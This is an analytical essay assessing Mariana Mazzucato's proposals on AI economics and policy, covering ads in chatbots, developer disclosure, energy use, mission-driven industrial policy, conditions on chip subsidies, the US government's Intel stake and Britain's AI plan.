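In *Resisting digital feudalism*, Mazzucato suggested that AI companies might charge for privacy, online safety, freedom from advertising or a small business's basic listing in search results. OpenAI soon made freedom from advertising a paid feature. In February 2026, it began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults using the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription, while keeping more expensive plans ad-free. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic announced the same month that its Claude chatbot would carry no ads.

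An ad below an answer is an attention rent only if the company also makes the answer worse or steers users away from something better. That will be harder to check than it was on Amazon, where researchers could compare sponsored results with organic results on the same page. A chatbot usually gives a single answer, with no visible ranking. Researchers could ask the same questions through free and paid accounts, but the comparison would work only if both used the same model.

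Chatbots also lack some features that keep people on platforms. Shoppers stay on Amazon partly because the sellers are there, whereas a chatbot is about as useful to one person however many others use it. Switching to a rival mostly means opening another app, though saved conversations and connections to email make leaving harder. These differences make the forecast less certain than the comparison with Amazon suggests. Good answers now would not disprove it, though, because attention rents are supposed to appear only after growth slows. A better test will be whether answers get worse after that on the subjects where advertisers pay the most.

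### What AI developers disclose

Mazzucato writes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide the sources of their training data, the guardrails on their models, how they enforce their terms of service, the harms their products cause, and how far they make money from users' attention. The charge was already too broad in February 2025, because Anthropic had published the principles behind Claude in 2023 and OpenAI had published rules for its models' behaviour in 2024. More information has come out since, but unevenly.

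| What she says they hide | What developers publish or the law requires |
|---|---|
| Training data | The EU's AI Act requires a public summary, including the main websites used, but not a list of every work |
| Guardrails | Both companies publish behaviour rules and safety test results; a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans |
| Enforcement of terms | Both companies publish selected cases of misuse |
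| Harms | Companies release occasional figures; OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning |
| Making money from attention | OpenAI has published its advertising principles; neither law requires figures on ads shown or time spent |

Voluntary disclosure can also shrink. A team led by Stanford researchers scores large developers on openness. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the team had also changed its questions. The largest gap in the table is in the last row, which covers the figures an investigator would need to detect an attention rent.

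### Energy and water

Mazzucato also criticises AI companies for the resources they use. Pollution lets a company leave part of its costs to others, though it isn't a rent. In *The ugly truth behind ChatGPT and other programs* (2024), first published in the Guardian, she writes that cloud infrastructure causes more greenhouse emissions than commercial flights, and that streaming the song "Despacito" five billion times used as much energy as heating 40,000 American homes for a year. Neither figure is specific to generative AI, since the first covers the whole cloud and the second covers videos watched by 2018.

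Her third figure is that cooling the machines that trained GPT-3 could have taken 700,000 litres of water. The estimate comes from a 2023 analysis by Shaolei Ren's team at the University of California, Riverside. That amount would fill less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool, and OpenAI had to train the model only once.

Everyday use matters more, but estimates of it differ enormously. Ren's team calculated that 10 to 50 ChatGPT queries used half a litre of water. He later called this too low by a factor of four, according to Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, which would make it 40 to 200 millilitres a query. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. Google's models were newer and more efficient, but its estimate also left out the water that power stations use, which Ren's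 team had included.

Google also said that the energy used by a typical prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. This weakens estimates that multiply an old per-query figure by today's usage. It doesn't show that total consumption is falling, and Google's data centres used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

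In 2025 Mazzucato quoted a warning from the International Energy Agency that electricity use by data centres, AI and cryptocurrency could double by 2026. The agency later forecast slower growth, with data centres' use rising from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. She also worries about local shortages, citing the English town of Bicester, where developers had to pause 7,000 planned homes because the grid lacked capacity. But she blames an outdated network and does not show that data centres caused the delay.

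### Existential risk and corporate power

Mazzucato has written little about existential risk, the possibility that AI escapes human control and destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Her 2024 and 2025 columns do not discuss it. Even in a Project Syndicate collection called *The AI Apocalypse*, the passage quoted from her and Ramos is about inequality and the direction of innovation.

She comes closest to comparing the two kinds of risk in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024), an essay written with O'Reilly and others for The Conversation. It opens with scientists who misjudged the future, including Einstein, who saw no sign that nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. It argues that the harm from companies' profit motives is easier to foresee than what AI will be able to do. That is a reason to study business models, but it doesn't make the less predictable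 dangers smaller, and Einstein's mistake was to expect too little of the technology.

The economist Maximilian Kasy goes further. He told the Stone Center (2025), a New York research centre on inequality, that stories of AI taking over serve certain interests by hiding the people in charge. He doubts that a takeover could happen, because an AI system optimises a number that a person picks. But optimising that number can produce results the person did not intend. An essay in Time describes a health system that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in. The system discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them. The essay concludes that AI harms have several root causes, one of which is that nobody knows how to make these systems reliably behave as intended.

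Loss of control over AI and concentrated power can both be real dangers, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. Breaking up the cloud companies would spread the income from AI without making any model more reliable, and a publicly owned model could misbehave as badly as a private one. Open-weight models weaken the largest labs, but developers cannot recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Strict safety rules could concentrate power further if only the richest companies could afford to follow them. Outside testing and disclosure are more likely to help with both dangers.

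## What she wants governments to do about AI

Mazzucato thinks governments usually act too late, leaving companies to build a technology and decide how to make money from it, then trying to regulate the damage. Her alternative is market shaping, which means setting the direction and terms of a market while it is still forming. She applied the idea to AI in *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* (2022), written with Marietje Schaake (a former member of the European Parliament), Seb Krier and Josh Entsminger. Four months before ChatGPT appeared, they argued that governments were racing to lead in AI and giving too little thought to what it should be for.

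At the end of that year, Mazzucato and Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO wrote a column, *AI in the Common Interest*, arguing that governments should choose a public goal and build enough expertise of their own to pursue it. Governments would then invest alongside companies that accept the goal, which Mazzucato calls "picking the willing", and attach conditions to the money. Mazzucato and Ramos argue against waiting because cleaning up after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic cost taxpayers a great deal. They add that a late intervention in AI might not work at all, because AI systems often surprise even their developers.

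The second reason also counts against acting early. If developers can't predict what their systems will do, a ministry that picks a direction now is guessing too. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, observing that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects.

Mazzucato supports regulating AI. In a 2024 Project Syndicate column, she and Fausto Gernone defended the EU's AI Act, even though its drafters had called the text "future-proof" and then had to rewrite it because of ChatGPT. But such rules mostly restrict what companies may do with AI, and she thinks governments should also influence the design of the technology itself, as they did with the internet and GPS. The US military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until the Clinton administration stopped the practice in 2000, after which navigation businesses multiplied.

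GPS supports the case for public ownership better than the case for early action. The government changed the terms some twenty years after the first satellites were launched, which was easy because it owned them. No government owns the leading AI models, so changing their terms later would require legislation or an agreement with the owners.

### What an AI mission would involve

Mazzucato suggests AI missions in healthcare, climate action and democratic participation. These are only subject areas, and by her own standard a mission needs a target and a date. Suppose a health service decided to halve the time between a patient's first visit and a cancer diagnosis within eight years. It might proceed like this:

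1. The health service publishes current waiting times, so that anyone can check progress.
2. Hospitals pool their scans in a secure dataset under public control.
3. The government offers a fixed price for any system that shortens the wait safely, whether or not it uses AI.
4. Companies that win contracts accept conditions, such as an affordable price for public hospitals.
5. Independent researchers compare hospitals with and without each system, and the government stops paying for the ones that don't help.

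The third step comes from the Apollo programme, in which NASA set the goal and left contractors to find the solutions. Governments have plenty of buying power to do the same, since public procurement totals about $13 trillion a year worldwide, according to the IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024). The last step resembles how ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, funds projects: it pays in phases and can withdraw money from those that miss their milestones. It had backed 1,294 projects by September 2021, and about one in seven had gone on to attract private funding by the following January.

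John Kay, a British economist, reviewed her 2021 book *Mission Economy* for the Financial Times and doubted that Apollo was much of a model. He argued that Apollo succeeded because the goal was specific, scientists already understood the basic physics and politicians would pay almost any price. President Nixon's "war on cancer" had none of these advantages. Mazzucato accepts in the book that social problems are harder than moon landings because they involve politics and behaviour as well as technology. Her answer is to give citizens more say in setting the goals. That might make a mission more legitimate, but it would not provide scientific knowledge that the mission lacks.

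Of Mazzucato's AI missions, faster diagnosis meets Kay's conditions reasonably well, but "democratic participation" has no defined endpoint. One of AI's best-known scientific successes, Google DeepMind's prediction of protein structures, had a precise target and relied on a public database that scientists had been filling since 1971. But no ministry had declared it a mission, so it is better evidence for public data and clear targets than for central direction.

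### Conditions on public money

In *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, an excerpt from her latest book, Mazzucato (2026) bases the public's claim on AI partly on DARPA's funding of speech-recognition research at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford Research Institute in the 1970s. The claim is weaker for today's chatbots, because Google researchers published the design behind them in 2017 and companies have paid for most of the training since. But governments are still putting new money into chips and computing, and they can set terms for that money regardless of who funded the earlier research.

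Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, set out the possible terms. (Dani Rodrik is an economist at Harvard.) A subsidy for building a factory will produce a factory, and they don't count that as a condition. A condition asks for something the subsidy doesn't already reward, and they sort such requests into four types. For AI, these might be:

- **Access:** a company that trains a model on a public computer lets universities use the model cheaply.
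- **Direction:** a data centre that receives a grant runs on low-carbon power.
- **Profit sharing:** the government gets shares or royalties if the product succeeds.
- **Reinvestment:** the company puts its profits into research or training rather than share buybacks.

Mazzucato and Rodrik also ask whether the conditions are fixed or negotiable, who bears the losses, and how anyone will check compliance. They describe programmes from several countries but acknowledge that they did not measure whether the conditions worked.

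The most relevant case is the US CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion of taxpayers' money for semiconductor factories and let the Commerce Department choose the recipients. Companies could not spend the grants on buybacks or dividends, and they had to limit expansion in China for ten years. Those with projects above $150 million also had to plan childcare for their workers and share unexpectedly high profits. Mazzucato treats the profit sharing as a model, but the department capped it at 75 percent of the grant, so even a very successful project would have returned less than the public put in.

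Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who blame excessive rules for America's failure to build, think that conditions like childcare slow investment down. Mazzucato replies that somebody chooses the terms of every contract, and that strict terms can push companies to innovate. She and Rodrik concede that a long "shopping list" of conditions would stifle innovation, and the NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality* similarly warns about badly designed social conditions. The CHIPS Act's conditions didn't stop companies from seeking grants. Makers of the most advanced chips asked for more than $70 billion when the Commerce Department planned to give them $28 billion. But the act also offered a 25 percent tax credit with far fewer conditions, while direct grants typically covered 5 to 15 percent of a project's cost, so the investment boom is weak evidence of how companies respond to conditions.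 Mazzucato would have also required worker representatives on company boards, which companies might have resisted more.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged Intel's unpaid grants for shares. Mazzucato had recommended public stakes for years, and this one shows what can happen when a government takes the shares without the rest of her programme. Intel announced most of the new terms itself:

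| | Original grants | August 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, as Intel met milestones | $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants at once, and $3.2 billion later from a military chip programme called Secure Enclave |
| Public return | A share of profits above a threshold | 9.9 percent of the company |
| If Intel breaks its commitments | The government could reclaim money | No claw-back on the $2.2 billion already paid |
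| Public say in the company | No board seat | No board seat, and a promise to vote with the board on most matters |

Mazzucato approved of equity in principle but called the Intel purchase "completely unaligned with any strategy" (Marketplace, *Trump 2.0 seems to embrace state capitalism*, 2025). She described the president's approach as "crony capitalism" in a Politico interview reported in Futurism's *Trump Card*. In *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025), the legal scholar James Fallows Tierney objects that taxpayers took on risk and gave up control. Tierney also doubts that the deal was lawful, because Congress had authorised grants and had not adopted an amendment requiring equity stakes.

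The government's Intel stake has done well as an investment so far. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the shares at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is 2.7 times the $8.9 billion that the government agreed to pay. The deal Mazzucato criticised has therefore done better at sharing rewards than the capped arrangement she praised. It did worse on direction, because the government gave up its means of influencing what Intel does.

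ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) raised a different objection, that issuing new shares to the government dilutes existing owners and makes it harder for Intel to raise capital later. Shareholders had reason to complain, because Intel was giving up a tenth of the company for grants it had already won. Court documents described by Stan (2026), in *Rejection will have consequences*, show that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, and a judge is due to hear the shareholder's case on 10 December.

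Mazzucato's example of a stake the government missed is Tesla, which received a $465 million government loan around the time that Solyndra received $500 million. She argues that shares in Tesla could have covered the loss on Solyndra. The share prices she gives, $9 in 2009 and between $258 and $479 in 2013, are wrong. Tesla did not list its shares until 2010, and they stayed below $200 throughout 2013. The loan agreement involved three million shares, which would have been worth about $270 million when Tesla repaid the loan in May 2013, a little over half of the Solyndra guarantee. If the government had held them for another decade, it would have made billions. A public investor needs a rule for when to sell, and her excerpt doesn't include one.

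### Data, taxes, computing and audits

Mazzucato's most disputed proposal is a public repository that would own people's data and sell it to technology companies, with the public helping to decide how to use both the data and the money. She made it in *Let's make private data into a public good* (2018), an MIT Technology Review essay adapted from *The Value of Everything*. Balkan replied in *Out of the frying pan and into the fire* (2018) that a public good cannot rest on the systematic violation of human rights. In *Mariana Mazzucato's proposals for data governance are concerning*, the digital rights specialist Michael Veale argued that a body that earns money from data has an incentive to collect more of it, whereas European law requires organisations to collect as little as they need. He added that if paying for a technology gives a country a claim on the data the technology produces,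 rich countries will hold most of the claims.

These objections seem decisive against selling personal data, but Mazzucato's newer example avoids most of them. From 2016 Barcelona treated the city's data as a commons and gave residents cryptographic tools to decide who could see their own data. That scheme protects people better than a repository would, but it doesn't raise money from technology companies.

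In a 2025 column that Arab News republished, Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti proposed a digital windfall tax on AI platforms, with the proceeds going to open-source AI and public innovation. They did not say whether it would fall on profits or sales. A tax on profits would collect little from loss-making AI labs and more from the chip and cloud companies that supply them, where rents are easier to find. A tax on sales would also reach the labs, but they could pass it on to customers. When Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on the revenues of search engines, social networks and online marketplaces in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a surcharge to ads. Such taxes also anger the US government. Canada dropped its version in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

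Some of the money would pay for public AI infrastructure. Mazzucato and Valletti cite EuroStack, a plan to build European alternatives at every level from chips to software. They describe it as an EU initiative, though researchers, campaigners and companies started it. Its supporters estimated in a 2025 report that it would cost €300 billion over ten years. A white paper also called *Public AI* proposes public goods at each layer of AI, and public utilities to run whole systems. Taxpayers would carry the risk that these fall behind private competitors, of which Amazon alone spent more than $100 billion on capital investment in 2025.

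Mazzucato and Valletti want governments to connect and add to existing assets, "not necessarily replacing Big Tech's assets entirely". A public computer too small to train the most advanced models could still let universities test them and give public researchers some first-hand experience, but it would do little to reduce the cloud companies' rents.

Compulsory algorithmic audits would cost taxpayers least. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check whether their answers change when advertisers pay, something outsiders would struggle to see. The EU already makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly independent audit of how they comply with the Digital Services Act. Because the platform hires the auditor, it may choose a lenient one. A regulator could reduce that risk by picking the auditor and billing the company.

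### Britain's AI plan

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, aimed to increase public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030 and to use AI throughout the public sector. Technology companies committed £14 billion. Before the country's first AI summit, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2023) had argued for a more mission-driven approach in *Artificial Intelligence for Public Value Creation*.

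Mazzucato and Valletti objected more to the terms than to the amount of money. They thought the goals were vague and feared that public funds would flow to American cloud companies, leaving Britain with debt and "crucial infrastructure in foreign hands". They cited the National Health Service's contract with Palantir, an American data company, as an example of what to avoid. They also questioned why the head of Microsoft UK was chairing the government's industrial strategy council. In the journal Renewal, Shearer and Davies similarly warned against partnerships that use the state to increase the profits of Microsoft or BlackRock.

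In place of such deals, they wanted the government to act as "investor of first resort" for smaller British companies. They also suggested considering proposals to reverse Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. This is the weakest part of the column. Google has since merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An independent DeepMind would have needed another backer willing to lose that much, and the column doesn't name one.

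The government has since moved some way towards her proposals on investment. In June 2026 it funded computer access for open-source developers (Saran, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*, 2026). In October it promised to help British AI firms grow (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A month later a state unit called Sovereign AI invested in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). These steps match her proposals on home-grown and open-source AI more closely than those on taxes or audits. Ministers have also kept seeking investment from American companies, which pledged £31 billion during President Trump's visit in September 2025.

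The sums are modest. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the plan at £1.1 billion, while the technology executives in *Resilience or reliance* (Koopman, 2026) asked for more than £20 billion. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Twenty times as many chips would still provide less than 1 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated the world's AI chips had in January 2026.

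### Why state capacity comes first

All of these instruments need officials who understand the technology well enough to write a profit-sharing clause, judge whether a model meets its target and read an audit. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mazzucato and her doctoral student Rosie Collington argue that governments have lost such people by relying on consultants. When a department hires a firm to supply a skill it lacks, the firm's staff learn from the work rather than the department's, so the department has to hire again next time. According to Social Europe's summary of a related column by the pair, they say this reliance also undermines democratic accountability.

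The cycle is plausible, but it may not begin with the consultants. Governments that freeze recruitment and pay far less than technology companies will have gaps to fill, and banning consultants would leave them open. Mazzucato told Marketplace that her "biggest worry" about American policy was reduced state capacity, and she blamed the rhetoric around DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, for making it worse.

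She wants governments to build capacity and to act early, but doing both is difficult because a government may need years to build expertise, while AI changes within months. Measures that require less judgement, such as standard conditions on grants, could start sooner than a full mission.

### Capture and political power

Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, objected that a government that shapes markets gives companies more reason to influence it. He and the journalist Bethany McLean were interviewing Mazzucato for Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t* in September 2026. He said that every lobbyist claims to serve the common good, and that although Mazzucato wants the government to redesign markets, the companies in those markets keep capturing it.

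In that interview, Mazzucato proposed writing public goals into contracts from the beginning. With Rodrik she goes further and argues that a state without goals of its own is easier to capture, because it ends up serving business. They borrow the sociologist Peter Evans's idea of "embedded autonomy", which holds that officials should be close enough to companies to know what is feasible and independent enough to refuse them. Evans found that South Korea managed this better than India or Brazil. Mazzucato and Rodrik describe a capable state without explaining how a captured one becomes capable. Contract terms can also be abandoned. Intel's grants included profit-sharing and claw-back terms from the start, but a later administration gave them up in a single agreement.

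*The Common Good Economy* (2026) proposes safeguards. Its "compass" has five elements: a clear purpose, public participation, shared knowledge, shared rewards, and transparency. Introducing the book in June, Mazzucato acknowledged that her earlier ideas could serve the arms industry as easily as a health service. She welcomed the British Labour government's adoption of five missions but objected that one of them was growth, which leaves open what should grow and for whom. She also warned of "mission-washing", in which governments use her vocabulary and carry on as before.

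A review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (SSIR, 2026) praises the book's examples but finds its principles too loose to prevent this. "Reward sharing" could mean anything from a year-end bonus to full public ownership, and an AI company could claim to practise it by offering schools a few free accounts. The reviewer also thinks Mazzucato says too little about why governments so rarely use the tools she recommends, given how much lobbying power and ownership matter. The London borough of Camden, where she co-chaired a commission on renewal, created a £30 million fund for local enterprises and let residents help decide how to spend it. But Camden did not have to take that money from a company determined to keep it, whereas a government that taxed or set terms for the largest AI companies would face that resistance.
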